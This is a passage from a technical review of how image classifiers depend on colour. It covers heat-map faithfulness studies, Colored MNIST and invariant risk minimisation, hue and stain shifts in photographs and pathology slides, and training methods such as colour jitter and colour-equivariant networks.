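$$S(\lambda,k) = \mathbb{E}[M \mid \lambda \text{ painted } k] - \mathbb{E}[M \mid \lambda \text{ unpainted}],$$

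where $M$ is that probability. Any paint hides the texture underneath, so the comparison between paints is what matters. If every colour lowers the probability by 0.3, the network probably needed the hidden detail. If green and blue lower it by 0.3 and red leaves it unchanged, the network probably needed that part to be red.

The maps for a stop sign showed that red mattered around the edge. For many ImageNet photographs, the five maps were nearly the same, which suggests that ResNet50 relied on detail more than on colour. This is consistent with Burgert and colleagues' finding that accuracy fell only slightly when images were greyscale.

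The method also helped to diagnose a mistake by a network trained on German traffic signs, which misclassified a "priority road" sign as "no vehicles". Painting the centre red raised the network's score for the correct sign. Hatakeyama and colleagues suggest that overexposure had washed out the colour. However, the centre of a German priority sign is yellow, which was not among the five paints, so red may have acted as a substitute for yellow.

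The paints also differ in lightness. By the usual greyscale formula, green has a brightness of 150 and blue only 29, so a difference between their maps could reflect contrast rather than hue. Paints of equal brightness would be a better test. Each map also took 8,000 runs of the classifier, which is a lot of computation for a first check.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Even the location a heat map marks may be misleading. In a well-known 2019 example, a heat map marked a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses, and researchers concluded that the classifier was using the watermark. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested this kind of reasoning in *Feature salience* (2026).

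They took 9,600 pictures of cats and dogs and made three versions of the set. In the "confounded" version, a pale, translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, so it helped to predict the label. In the "balanced" version it appeared on half of each, and in the third version it never appeared. For each version they trained 25 small convolutional networks, using five data splits and five sets of starting weights.

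The next table shows how well the networks told dogs from cats. Each figure is the percentage of random dog-cat pairs in which the network gives the dog the higher "dog" score, so guessing would score 50.

| Training pictures | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermarks | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

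The networks trained on confounded pictures did much worse once the watermark stopped predicting the label, so they had relied on it. The balanced networks did about equally well on all three sets. A useful heat map should therefore give the watermark much more importance in the confounded networks than in the balanced ones.

Clark and colleagues measured this with the relative importance of the watermark (RIW), which is the average importance of a watermark pixel divided by the average importance of a pixel in the whole picture. The watermark covered 12 per cent of the picture, so an RIW of 2 means that it received 24 per cent of the importance. They tested five methods, including two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the inputs. For comparison, they also treated two things as if they were heat maps: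 the output of a simple edge filter and the brightness of the picture itself. Neither involves a network. These are the averages for dogs with a watermark:

| Method | Confounded networks | Balanced networks | Networks that never saw a watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.36 | 1.21 | 1.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.80 | 1.64 | 2.31 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.79 | 1.63 | 2.26 |
| LRP-ε | 1.84 | 1.65 | 2.17 |
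| LRP-αβ | 1.94 | 1.62 | 2.87 |
| Edge filter | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Brightness | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

For the same dogs without the watermark, every average was between 0.97 and 1.24. All five methods marked the watermark whether or not it had helped to predict the label, and the edge filter gave a similar result. The presence of a watermark explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in RIW, depending on the method, while the difference between confounded and balanced training explained only 2 to 3 per cent. Clark and colleagues conclude that visual prominence (salience) influences these maps far more than information about the task does.

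The high values in the last column are partly justified. Networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse when one appeared, so the watermark did affect their output. A balanced network may also use the watermark, because it can detect an ear under a bright letter by correcting for the letter's brightness. That would be a kind of reliance but not a shortcut, and someone looking at the map could not tell which it was.

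The maps also did not highlight the absence of the watermark. The watermark was always in the same place, so an empty space there was evidence for "cat", but the confounded networks' maps gave that space only about average importance. A missing colour might be just as hard to see on a map.

### Light and dark pictures

Clark and colleagues then reversed the number scale, so that 1 stood for the darkest value and 0 for the brightest, and trained new networks. The pictures were unchanged and accuracy was about the same. But with gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, adding the watermark now lowered the importance of that area instead of raising it. The same happened with integrated gradients in the confounded and balanced networks.

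The formula for integrated gradients helps to explain why:

$$a_j = (x_j - b_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_j}\bigl(b + t(x-b)\bigr)\,dt.$$

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a reference picture $b$ to the real picture $x$, then multiplies that average by $x - b$. The reference is normally all zeros, so a pixel value of 0 gets no importance, however much the network depends on it. If a classifier recognises red apples by subtracting blue from red, the absence of blue affects its output, but this method would assign importance only to the red channel.

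A second experiment changed a property of the whole picture, its lightness. It used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, encoded as hue, lightness and saturation instead of red, green and blue. In the confounded set, half of the animals were darker than normal and half of the vehicles were lighter. In the balanced set, a quarter of each class was darker and a quarter lighter. In the baseline set, all the pictures had the same spread of lightness. Networks trained on the confounded set scored 96.8 on pictures with the same confound but only 64.3 on the balanced set, so they relied heavily on lightness.

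This test used the relative importance of lightness (RIL), the importance of the lightness channel divided by the average for the three channels. RIL ranges from 0 to 3, and 1 means that lightness received an equal share. Dark pictures were as informative as light ones, so a good method should have given both a high RIL in the confounded networks. Four of the five methods instead gave lighter pictures a higher RIL than darker ones, however the network had been trained. Only deconvolution gave the expected results, but it had failed the watermark test.

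Clark and colleagues did not vary hue, but their result suggests that splitting importance into hue, lightness and saturation can mislead. On their scale, pure red has a hue of 0, so integrated gradients with a reference of zero would give the hue of a pure red apple no importance, even in a classifier that used only hue.

The study tested only small networks of one general type, used each method's default settings, and did not include Grad-CAM or plain gradients. The small difference between confounded and balanced networks was statistically reliable, so the maps did contain some information about training, but too little to judge a single network by.

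### Can a map reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They planted one of three shortcuts in training pictures of hands, knees or dogs: a written hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if adding it to pictures of other classes switched the network's answer to the shortcut's class more than 85 per cent of the time. For a normal network, this figure had to be below 10 per cent.

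They then compared the heat maps with an ideal map that marked only the tag, using a similarity score where 1 means identical. On pictures of dogs with a tag, the gradient maps scored 0.71 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.76 for normal networks, which did not. For the three other heat-map methods, the maps of networks that relied on the tag scored higher, but only by 0.02 to 0.07. The maps could find a visible tag, but they also marked it for networks that did not use it. All the methods did poorly on the blurred background.

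Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate whether they would recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model. Only some of the 200 were warned about the possible shortcuts. The median rating for the faulty network was 4 without an explanation and 3 with heat maps, whether or not people had been warned. The maps made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the network. Only the group given both a warning and concept activation vectors, which score named concepts, had a median of 2.

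None of the planted shortcuts was a colour. The blur is probably the closest comparison because it changes how an area looks without adding an object. It was also the hardest to detect. A change of colour across a whole picture may be even harder to detect. Tong and Kagal expect changes in lighting to go unnoticed because people look for an object on the heat map.

Their own counts show that heat maps may reveal little about the strength of a bias. They examined 200 Grad-CAM maps for each of several networks that told doctors from nurses. The face, hair or another feature linked to gender was marked in 32 maps when training included equal numbers of men and women in each job, and in 38 when all the doctors were men and all the nurses women, while the gap in accuracy between groups rose from 2.0 to 19.4 percentage points.

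Later work has tried to replace visual inspection with measurement. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025) object that most studies examine maps one at a time and assume that people can see the shortcut. For example, a network can predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray using signs that people do not notice. Their method looks for correlations in how maps rank different regions. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) averages importance within named parts of many pictures, and reports shortcuts that barely affected accuracy. Both methods could show that a network often uses the sky, but not whether it uses the sky's colour. They also start from ordinary heat maps, so they may share those maps' bias towards conspicuous features.

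### Maps that change with the light

Changing a picture's colours can also change its heat map. In *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (2022), Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim shifted photographs from wearable cameras towards orange or blue, as a camera with the wrong white balance would. They then correlated the Grad-CAM map of each shifted picture with the map of the original.

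The heat maps differed more from the originals as the colour shift grew. Shifts towards orange had a larger effect than shifts towards blue, partly because they changed the pixel values more, but blur distorted the maps more than either. Training the network further on colour-shifted pictures made the maps less like the originals and left accuracy about the same. When Zhang and colleagues also penalised the network during training for producing maps that differed from the originals, both the maps and the accuracy improved.

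They call a map faithful if it resembles the map of the unshifted picture, but such a map may not show what the network used. If orange light makes a network use the table instead of the cup, a map that moves to the table is correct. Anyone who compares maps across lighting conditions should therefore check whether the class score has changed too. The extra training also produces a different network, whose tidier maps do not explain the old one.

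### Reading a guess into a map

People may use what they already believe to interpret what a heat map leaves unclear. In *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match*, Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues (2023) call this confirmation bias. They give the example of a doctor who sees a map marking fat in the liver and assumes that the network has learned to recognise fatty liver. Similarly, a viewer who expects a network to use shape could see a map marking a red apple and assume that the network recognised the apple's shape.

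An experiment by Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues suggests that people's readings of heat maps are unreliable. Fifty people looked at heat maps of pictures with captions and judged whether the picture or the caption had mattered more to the network. They were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 for guessing, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), another study with human participants, warns that maps may lead people to neglect general properties such as colour, which no single pixel can represent.

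Cinà and colleagues propose writing the guess as a rule and testing it on many heat maps. In one task, a network had to decide whether the only red shape in a picture was big or small compared with the others. The network was right 91.5 per cent of the time. One rule was that the red shape should receive at least 10 per cent of the importance in a map. Its share was low, and even the red, largest and smallest shapes together usually received less than half. Cinà and colleagues conclude that the network relied on spurious correlations.

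That conclusion may be too strong. A network has to examine all the shapes to find out which are largest and smallest. The test also does not correct for area, so a shape covering 2 per cent of the picture would need five times the average importance per pixel to reach 10 per cent of the total. And it assumes that the maps reflect the network, as Cinà and colleagues acknowledge. Testing a written rule protects against wishful reading, but a rule about importance on the red shape only tests where the importance falls, not whether the network responded to the colour red.

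### Where a heat map still helps

A heat map is most useful when the suspected cue is visible and separate from the object. For example, if a blue sticker appears beside many harmless skin lesions, a map that highlights the sticker rather than the skin is a good reason to investigate. More generally, *Grad-CAM* reports that its maps helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one.

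*Hide and Seek* (2026) uses this kind of colour cue to test explanation methods. It adds a solid block of colour, different for each class but always in the same position, to a share of the training pictures that varies from 0 to 100 per cent. The networks rely more on the block as that share rises, so researchers can check whether an explanation method detects the change.

Comparing a case with normal ones can also help. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) studies classifiers that use both pictures and text, and measures how much importance each receives. Planting a marker in pictures of digits raised the picture's average share of importance from 39.6 to 74.9 per cent. The method compared each case with a reference set and flagged every picture-based shortcut without false alarms, although the test groups were small. It can detect a shift towards the picture as a whole, but it doesn't identify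 a shift towards a colour.

For the skin lesions, Adebayo and colleagues would advise using photographs that contain the sticker and computing the map for the class the sticker appears with. Clark and colleagues' results suggest adding a control, such as the map from a network trained on photographs where the sticker was equally common in both classes. If the sticker stands out only in the maps from the network being tested, that network has probably learned to use it.

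Even then, the map does not show that the sticker's colour matters, because a sticker also has a shape and an edge. Editing the photograph is the stronger test. If covering the sticker with matching skin changes the score but repainting it red does not, the network depends on the sticker but not on its blue colour.

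## What happens when the colours of the images change?

Changing the colours of images reduces a classifier's accuracy only if the classifier relies on colour. The loss can range from negligible to almost total, and a classifier misled by colour may remain confident in its wrong answers. A dataset of coloured digits shows how this happens.

### Colored MNIST

In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues made Colored MNIST from a standard collection of handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then reversed a random quarter of the labels. A classifier that puts every digit in the correct group therefore matches the label 75 per cent of the time.

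They also coloured each digit red or green. The colour matched the label (red for 1, green for 0) in 90 per cent of one training set, 80 per cent of the other and 10 per cent of the test set. A classifier that relies on colour alone therefore averages 85 per cent accuracy across the two training sets but scores 10 per cent on the test set.

A classifier that also used the digit would do no better. In the combined training sets, the label indicated by the colour is 5.7 times as likely as the other label (0.85/0.15), while the label indicated by the digit is only 3 times as likely (0.75/0.25). The best classifier for the training data therefore follows colour whenever the two cues disagree. The table compares these calculated scores with the published results, in per cent.

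| Classifier | Training sets (average) | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only (calculated) | 85 | 10 |
| Digit only (calculated) | 75 | 75 |
| Ordinary training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Ordinary training on greyscale digits | 73.5 | 73.0 |

The network with ordinary training mostly followed colour. No rule could score above 85 per cent on new images of this kind, but the network scored higher than that on its training images, so it must also have memorised some of them. It scored a little above 10 per cent on the test images, so it sometimes used the digit.

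### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) keeps the two training sets separate and looks for a way to score images so that those with the same score are equally likely to have label 1, whichever set they come from. A score based on colour fails this test because the best score for a red digit, in log odds, is $\ln 9 = 2.20$ in one set and $\ln 4 = 1.39$ in the other. A score based on the digit passes because its best value is $\ln 3 = 1.10$ in both.

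The practical version of IRM minimises

$$\sum_e \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\lVert \nabla_{w|w=1} R^e(w\,\Phi) \right\rVert^2 \right],$$

where $\Phi$ is the network's score and $R^e(\Phi)$ is its average loss on training set $e$. The second term measures how quickly the loss on that set would change if one multiplied all the scores by a number $w$ slightly different from 1. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty.

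For a colour score fitted to the combined training sets, the slope is $-0.087$ in one set and $+0.087$ in the other. The squares of these slopes are tiny, and colour has the lower ordinary loss, so the digit rule has a lower total loss than this colour rule only when $\lambda$ is above about 19.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, showed how much the results depend on which images are used to choose a network's settings. They trained networks with 20 random choices of settings and kept the best. When they picked the best using held-out images from the training sets, IRM scored 10.1 per cent on the test set with reversed colours, and ordinary training scored 10.0. When they used images from the test set instead, IRM scored 65.2 per cent and ordinary training 30.0. Networks that follow colour do well on held-out training images, so using those images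 leads to the wrong settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider the second procedure a valid comparison, because a real user would not have labelled test images.

*How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) points to another difference between the two studies. The original experiment used 25,000 images for each weight update, and the later one used fewer than 512. With 100 images, the random error in the slope is about 0.06, or about two-thirds of the 0.087 that the penalty has to detect. With 25,000 images, the error is about 0.004.

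IRM has also failed on other versions of the task. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) divided coloured digits into training sets in two other ways. IRM did no better than ordinary training on either, while a classifier trained on greyscale digits worked perfectly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found that the practical penalty failed more visibly when colour was the stable cue and the digit was the unreliable one. The original result shows that a network can learn to ignore a misleading colour, but IRM does not do this reliably.

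### Rotated hues and changing light

The colours in photographs rarely reverse so neatly. A common test rotates every hue by the same angle around the colour wheel. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) rotated the hues of ImageNet photographs by ten angles, including zero, and also converted the photographs to greyscale. They compared several versions of ResNet-34, a standard convolutional network. The table gives each network's shape bias, measured by a test that sets shape against texture, and its accuracy in per cent.

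| Training | Shape bias | Original | Ten hue angles | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.21 | 73.9 | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| With repainted textures | 0.43 | 72.2 | 62.3 | 62.5 |
| Adversarial | 0.57 | 66.0 | 50.6 | 49.5 |

The ordinary network's average accuracy over the nine rotated angles is about 60.5 per cent. Wrong hues therefore lowered its accuracy by an average of 13 points, and missing hues by 11. The loss from wrong hues was much larger at some angles than at others. Greyscale reduced accuracy more here than in the 16-category test by Burgert and colleagues, probably because this network had to sort images into 1,000 narrow classes.

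The table also shows that a preference for shape over texture does not make a network robust to changes of colour. Adversarial training, which uses images with small changes designed to mislead the network, gave the strongest shape bias and the largest losses when colours changed. Kihara and colleagues suggest that such a network learns to avoid fine texture and may then rely more on colour.

Hue rotation is a poor imitation of a camera with the wrong white balance, which multiplies the red, green and blue channels by different amounts. If the camera raises red by a fifth and lowers blue by a fifth, a grey wall of (128, 128, 128) becomes a dull orange of about (154, 128, 102). Hue rotation leaves the wall grey, because grey has no hue. We therefore can't infer how well a network will classify images taken in orange indoor light from its accuracy under rotated hues. Zhang and colleagues shifted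 the white balance, but mainly to see how heat maps changed.

Dimmer light lowers all three colour channels together and can leave the hue unchanged. Lightness can still be a shortcut, as it was in the animal and vehicle pictures of Clark and colleagues. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) gives another example, in which a robot controlled by a model had to pick up an object of a given colour while a spotlight disturbed the scene. A model trained with only small variations in brightness and saturation could tell the colours apart in normal light, where it never picked up an object of the wrong colour, but it succeeded in only 45 per cent of attempts under the spotlight. Wider variations during training raised this to 88.8 per cent.

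### Tissue stains

Image colours also vary in hospitals. Pathologists usually stain tissue with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most other structures pink. The exact colours depend on the laboratory's chemicals and procedure and on the scanner that digitises the slide.

Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology*, simulated such differences. They first converted each pixel value $I$ to an optical density, $-\log(I/255)$, which measures how much light the tissue absorbs. They then treated that density as a sum,

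$$i_H\,\mathbf{s}_H + i_E\,\mathbf{s}_E,$$

plus a small remainder. The vectors $\mathbf{s}_H$ and $\mathbf{s}_E$ give the colours of the two stains, and $i_H$ and $i_E$ give their amounts. Changing the amounts makes the slide paler or darker, while changing the vectors makes the two stain colours more or less alike. Neither change moves the cells.

The researchers tested 306 classifiers that detect a genetic feature of bowel cancers, using slides from 738 patients. They compared each classifier's AUC on the original slides with its AUC on four simulated versions. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The gap between a classifier's best and worst AUC ranged from 0.007 to 0.079.

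Making the two stains more alike caused the largest single loss, 0.078, but the median loss in that condition was only about 0.006. Of the classifiers, 127 did best with darker staining and only 65 with the original slides. The more accurate classifiers had slightly smaller gaps, but the relationship was too weak to judge a classifier's robustness from its accuracy, so a laboratory would have to test the classifier it plans to use.

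Hospitals' slides differ in ways that simulated stains do not cover. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) tested seven large pathology models, which turn small squares of tissue into lists of numbers for other programs to use. It used real slides of the same tissues, stained with 13 procedures and scanned on seven scanners. The task was to find the match for a given square among 256 candidates. Before fine-tuning, the models succeeded 75 to 98 per cent of the time across scanners and 56 to 83 per cent across stains. Part of this difference is not due to colour, because the differently stained slides came from neighbouring slices that did not contain exactly the same cells.

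The study also measured whether squares with similar numbers shared a tissue class or a hospital. Its robustness index is

$$\frac{SO}{SO+OS},$$

where $SO$ counts similar pairs of the same class from different hospitals, and $OS$ counts similar pairs of different classes from the same hospital. One original model scored 0.47, so sharing only a hospital was slightly more common than sharing only a class. The best original model scored 0.86.

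Further training on matched slides raised every model's index, by up to 0.37, to between 0.84 and 0.91. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports a similar average rise across ten models, from 0.72 to 0.87. In the first study, however, accuracy in predicting the tissue class from neighbouring squares changed by no more than 0.005 on average. The original models had recorded a lot of information about hospitals, but this had reduced their accuracy only slightly in this test.

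A change in colour could cause more errors when hospital and diagnosis are correlated. In The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection, each tissue source site code belongs to one institution and one type of cancer. A classifier could learn to recognise the source instead of the disease, and would then make errors on another hospital's slides.

Some changes of scanner barely affect a model's performance. *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images* tested a model that outlines tumours on slides from five scanners. Its average overlap with the correct outlines was between 82.9 and 84.6 per cent on every scanner. In *AI-assisted histomorphological stratification of endometrial cancer*, one model had an average AUC of 0.751 with one scanner and 0.755 with another. Adjusting all the slides to a standard stain colour did more harm than changing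 the scanner, lowering the model's average AUC from 0.761 to 0.688.

### Cameras and image files

Cameras and image files leave less visible traces. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studied whether networks use these traces as shortcuts. One comes from JPEG compression, which often saves space by storing colour at a lower resolution than brightness. Others come from sharpening, resizing, exposure time and the camera model.

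These traces can predict what a picture shows. In a collection of captioned web images, for example, pictures of birds tended to have different exposure times from pictures of kitchens. To test whether networks learn such links, Stojnić and colleagues recompressed the ImageNet training photographs with 22 combinations of JPEG quality and colour resolution. They assigned one combination to each class and varied the probability that a photograph received its class's combination instead of a random one.

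As the link between class and compression grew stronger, the networks became more accurate on test photographs with the same link and less accurate on the original test photographs. The loss was small for weak links and large for strong ones. The same network could therefore look better or worse than other networks, depending on whether the compression settings in the test matched those in training.

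Another test measured how much compression interferes with recognition. The researchers labelled each test photograph from the training photographs with the most similar activations. In one version, only photographs of the correct class had the same compression as the test photograph, and in the other, only photographs of the wrong classes did. A network that ignored compression would be equally accurate in both. The gap between the two accuracies widened as the link in training grew stronger.

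Networks trained on captioned web images showed a similar pattern for camera settings. The researchers made three training sets of 6.4 million images. The link between topics and camera settings was weaker than usual in one set, normal in another and stronger than usual in the third. Stronger links led to more interference.

Stojnić and colleagues did not separate the effect of colour from that of other image properties, so their study is better evidence about image files in general than about colour. JPEG quality affects fine detail as well as colour, exposure affects brightness and noise, and a camera model leaves several traces at once. The results do show that a network can pick up a cue that people would not notice, and that testing on images from the same source will not reveal the problem.

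### Describing a shift in words

Before asking whether a classifier can cope with new images, it helps to know how they differ from the old ones. The study by Gare and colleagues, which also contains the fruit test, describes the difference in attribute words. For each image $x$ and each word $j$ in a long list, they take CLIP's matching score, multiplied by 100, as $s_j(x)$. The shift in that word is

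$$\Delta_j = \operatorname{mean}_{x\,\in\,\text{new}} s_j(x) - \operatorname{mean}_{x\,\in\,\text{old}} s_j(x).$$

The method needs no class labels. Gare and colleagues used it to compare ImageNet with ImageNet-Sketch, which contains line drawings of the same classes. The words that rose most included "colorless", "gray", "cartoon" and "digital", while colour terms fell. For ImageNet-R, which contains art and other renditions, "cartoon", "painting" and "tattooed" rose.

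The profile can explain some mistakes. A language model given only the word "strawberry" describes strawberries as red and ripe. A classifier that compares pictures with such descriptions will score a sketched strawberry lower because the red is missing. With descriptions but no class names, CLIP's accuracy was 15.5 per cent on ImageNet and 9.6 per cent on the sketches.

The words can also improve the prompts. Gare and colleagues put the five words that had risen most into the phrase "A {attribute} photo of a {class}". This raised CLIP's accuracy on the sketches to 35.3 per cent, compared with 31.6 for the class name alone and 33.3 for "A photo of a {class}". About half of the gain came from the attribute words.

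A profile of averages can miss a serious shift. In Colored MNIST, about half of the digits are red in both training and test, so the averages for "red" and "green" would barely change. But among digits with label 1, the share of red falls from 85 per cent in training to 10 per cent in test. A separate profile for each class would reveal this, but it would require labels. The word scores also depend on CLIP's associations, since a picture that scores high on "ripe" tends to score high on "red" too.

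### Why a shift and reliance are both necessary

A profile of a shift describes the images, not the classifier. For the simple classifier $d = w_c\,c + w_s\,s$, a change in colour alone changes the score by

$$\Delta d = w_c\,\Delta c.$$

The change is zero if the colour stays the same or if the classifier gives colour no weight. Painting a red circle blue makes $\Delta c = -2$, which changes the colour and mixed classifiers' answers but not the shape classifier's. Knowing only that the circles turned blue is therefore not enough to predict which classifiers will fail.

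To predict whether a classifier will fail, one has to know how far the colours will move and in which direction, as well as how much it relies on colour. The mixed classifier has $w_c = 2$ and $w_s = 1$, so it labels a circle correctly until $c$ falls below −0.5. It therefore mislabels blue circles but not purple or grey ones.

The colours of images can change a lot without much effect on classifiers that rely little on colour. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) inverted the colours of photographs of house numbers. Ordinary classifiers already coped with new background colours, because the training photographs contained many different hues. A profile that describes the images in attribute words might have reported a large shift, even though the change did little harm.

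Images from a solar telescope provide the opposite case, in which a detector's reliance on colour stayed hidden because the colours had not changed. In *A Robust Deep Learning Framework for Prominence Detection through Composite Feature Representations*, Birch, Régnier and Morton (2026) trained a detector to find prominences, which are large structures of relatively cool gas above the edge of the Sun. The telescope measures only brightness at one ultraviolet wavelength, and software adds the colours. On test images with the usual colours, the detector found 75 per cent of the labelled prominences.

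The researchers then changed the colours in 15 of the test images. The detector still found some prominences when they copied the red channel into all three channels, but found none when they copied the green or the blue channel. This is partly because the green and blue channels contain little of the faint light from prominences, so the test removed information as well as colour.

Rearranging the channels is a fairer test because it keeps all the information. The detector did best when the red channel stayed in its usual place and worst in one of the arrangements that moved all three. It therefore relied on the artificial colours, even though its training included random changes of hue. The ordinary test score could not have shown this, because every image in that test used the same colours.

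The same shift can also affect some networks much more than others. In the experiment by Kihara and colleagues, switching to greyscale lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by 16.5 percentage points. A network trained only to imitate one that had learned from changes in brightness lost 0.9 points, although its accuracy was just 53.5 per cent to begin with.

### Does the classifier's confidence warn the user?

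In the simple model, the colour classifier becomes less confident when colour is missing, but not when it is misleading. It classifies a red circle correctly with 95 per cent confidence. For a grey circle its confidence falls to 50 per cent, which would warn a user who cannot check every label. For a blue circle it gives the wrong answer with 95 per cent confidence.

Colored MNIST shows the same problem across a whole test set. The classifier that makes the best use of colour and digit in the combined training sets is 94 per cent confident when the two cues agree and 65 per cent confident when they disagree. In training, its average confidence and its accuracy are both 85 per cent. The cues disagree more often in the test set, so its average confidence falls, but only to 74 per cent, while its accuracy falls to 10 per cent. On test images where the cues agree, it is still 94 per cent confident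 but is right only a quarter of the time.

Arjovsky and colleagues plotted the fraction of images with label 1 at each score their trained networks gave. The curves for the different sets of images were further apart with ordinary training than with IRM, so a score from an ordinarily trained network was a less reliable guide to the label. Some differences remained with IRM, especially at extreme scores.

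The solar detector is a more practical example. Birch and colleagues counted only detections with a confidence of at least 0.4. On the images made from the green channel, the detector found none of the labelled prominences, so every detection above the cut-off was false. It also usually reported more false prominences on these images than on any of the other three versions.

In pathology, a classifier's confidence can shift while its ranking of cases hardly changes. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) cites work by Thiringer and colleagues in which AUC was largely stable on rescanned slides but the probabilities shifted. AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a new scanner lowered every score by 1 on the log-odds scale, AUC would not change, but a probability of 62 per cent would become 38 per cent. A hospital that refers every case above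 50 per cent would no longer refer that case.

The small changes in AUC that Schoenpflug and colleagues found are therefore only partly reassuring. The researchers left changes in the scores themselves to future work. Rescanning also changes sharpness and other properties, so the shift in probabilities may not come from colour alone.

An out-of-distribution detector is a separate check that tries to flag unfamiliar images. Any detector that judges images one at a time would fail on Colored MNIST, because red and green versions of every digit also occur in training and only their proportions change. Colour and digit indicate the same label in 67.5 per cent of the training images and 30 per cent of the test images. A program that tracked this percentage over many images could detect the change without knowing the true labels, but somebody would have to choose colour and digit as the cues to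 compare in advance.

Whether a detector flags an unfamiliar combination, such as a blue circle, depends on what it measures. A detector that used only the colour classifier's score would not flag it, because a blue circle gets exactly the same score as a blue square. A detector that measured colour and shape separately would not flag it either, because blue objects and circles both occur in the training images. A detector that measured the two together would flag it, because the training images contain no blue circles. It would also flag the blue circle for the shape classifier, even though that classifier labels it correctly.

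## Can training reduce reliance on colour, and does that help?

Training can reduce a classifier's reliance on colour, sometimes almost to nothing. The simplest method, randomly changing the colours of the training pictures, raised one network's accuracy on recoloured flowers from 13 to 68 per cent. This helps when colour only happens to match the class in the training pictures, but when colour helps define the class, as with ripe fruit, it teaches the classifier to ignore useful evidence.

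### Random colours and grey pictures

Colour jitter randomly changes the hue, saturation, brightness and contrast of a training image each time the network processes it. The label stays the same, so colour becomes a poor predictor of it. Unlike invariant risk minimisation, the method does not need several training sets.

Suppose the mixed classifier, with weights of 2 for colour and 1 for shape, trains on circles and squares that are red or blue at random. Its average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the correct label) was 0.05 when colour matched shape, but rises to 0.68 because half of the pictures now have a misleading colour. Cutting the colour weight to 0 would lower the loss to 0.31, so training reduces that weight towards zero.

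Greyscale training removes colour. In the simple classifier, $c$ is then always 0, so the colour weight has no effect on the loss and training leaves it at its starting value. Anyone who uses the classifier must therefore convert new pictures to greyscale too. Some training methods turn only a random share of the pictures grey. The simple classifier then has to learn shape for the grey pictures, which prepares it for missing colour. But colour still predicts the label in the other pictures, so training does not reduce the colour weight, and the classifier remains unprepared for misleading colour.

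Greyscale training also leaves brightness as a possible shortcut. In *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023) trained networks on digits that each had a typical hue. A network given greyscale versions was 90 per cent accurate when every digit had exactly its typical hue, but 80 per cent accurate when the hues were random. The network could probably still tell some hues apart by their brightness.

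### Sharing filters across hues

Lengyel and colleagues designed their colour-equivariant network to use colour without having to relearn each shape in every colour. Its first layer has two extra copies of each filter, one with the hue rotated by 120 degrees and the other by 240. A 120-degree rotation moves the red weights to the green channel, the green weights to the blue and the blue weights to the red. If a filter learns to detect the edge of a red door, its copies can therefore detect the same edge on green and blue doors.

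If $H$ is a turn of the hue, $f$ a patch of the picture and $\psi$ a filter, then

$$(Hf)\cdot\psi = f\cdot(H^{-1}\psi).$$

Rotating an image's hue has the same effect on a filter's response as rotating the filter's hue in the opposite direction. So when a red car becomes green, the same response moves from one of the filter's three hue-rotated copies to another. "Equivariant" means that the output changes in a way that corresponds to the change in the input. Later layers can use the position of the response among the copies to identify the colour, but the network discards most of that information if it keeps only the largest of the three responses.

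The benefit was clearest when the network had to name both a digit and its colour. This task had 30 classes, some with very few training pictures. The equivariant network was 91 per cent accurate, an ordinary one 72 per cent and a greyscale one 24 per cent. Even a greyscale network that read every digit correctly would have scored 33 per cent, because it would have had to guess among three colours.

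On photographs, colour jitter made more difference than the new design. In the table, "shifted" is the average accuracy, in per cent, across hue rotations around the full colour wheel.

| Training | Flowers | Flowers, shifted | Cars | Cars, shifted | ImageNet | ImageNet, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8 | 13.4 | 76.5 | 55.6 | 69.7 | 54.7 |
| Colour jitter | 68.8 | 68.4 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 69.4 | 67.1 |
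| Equivariant | 68.2 | 33.3 | 76.2 | 67.2 | 66.9 | 56.9 |
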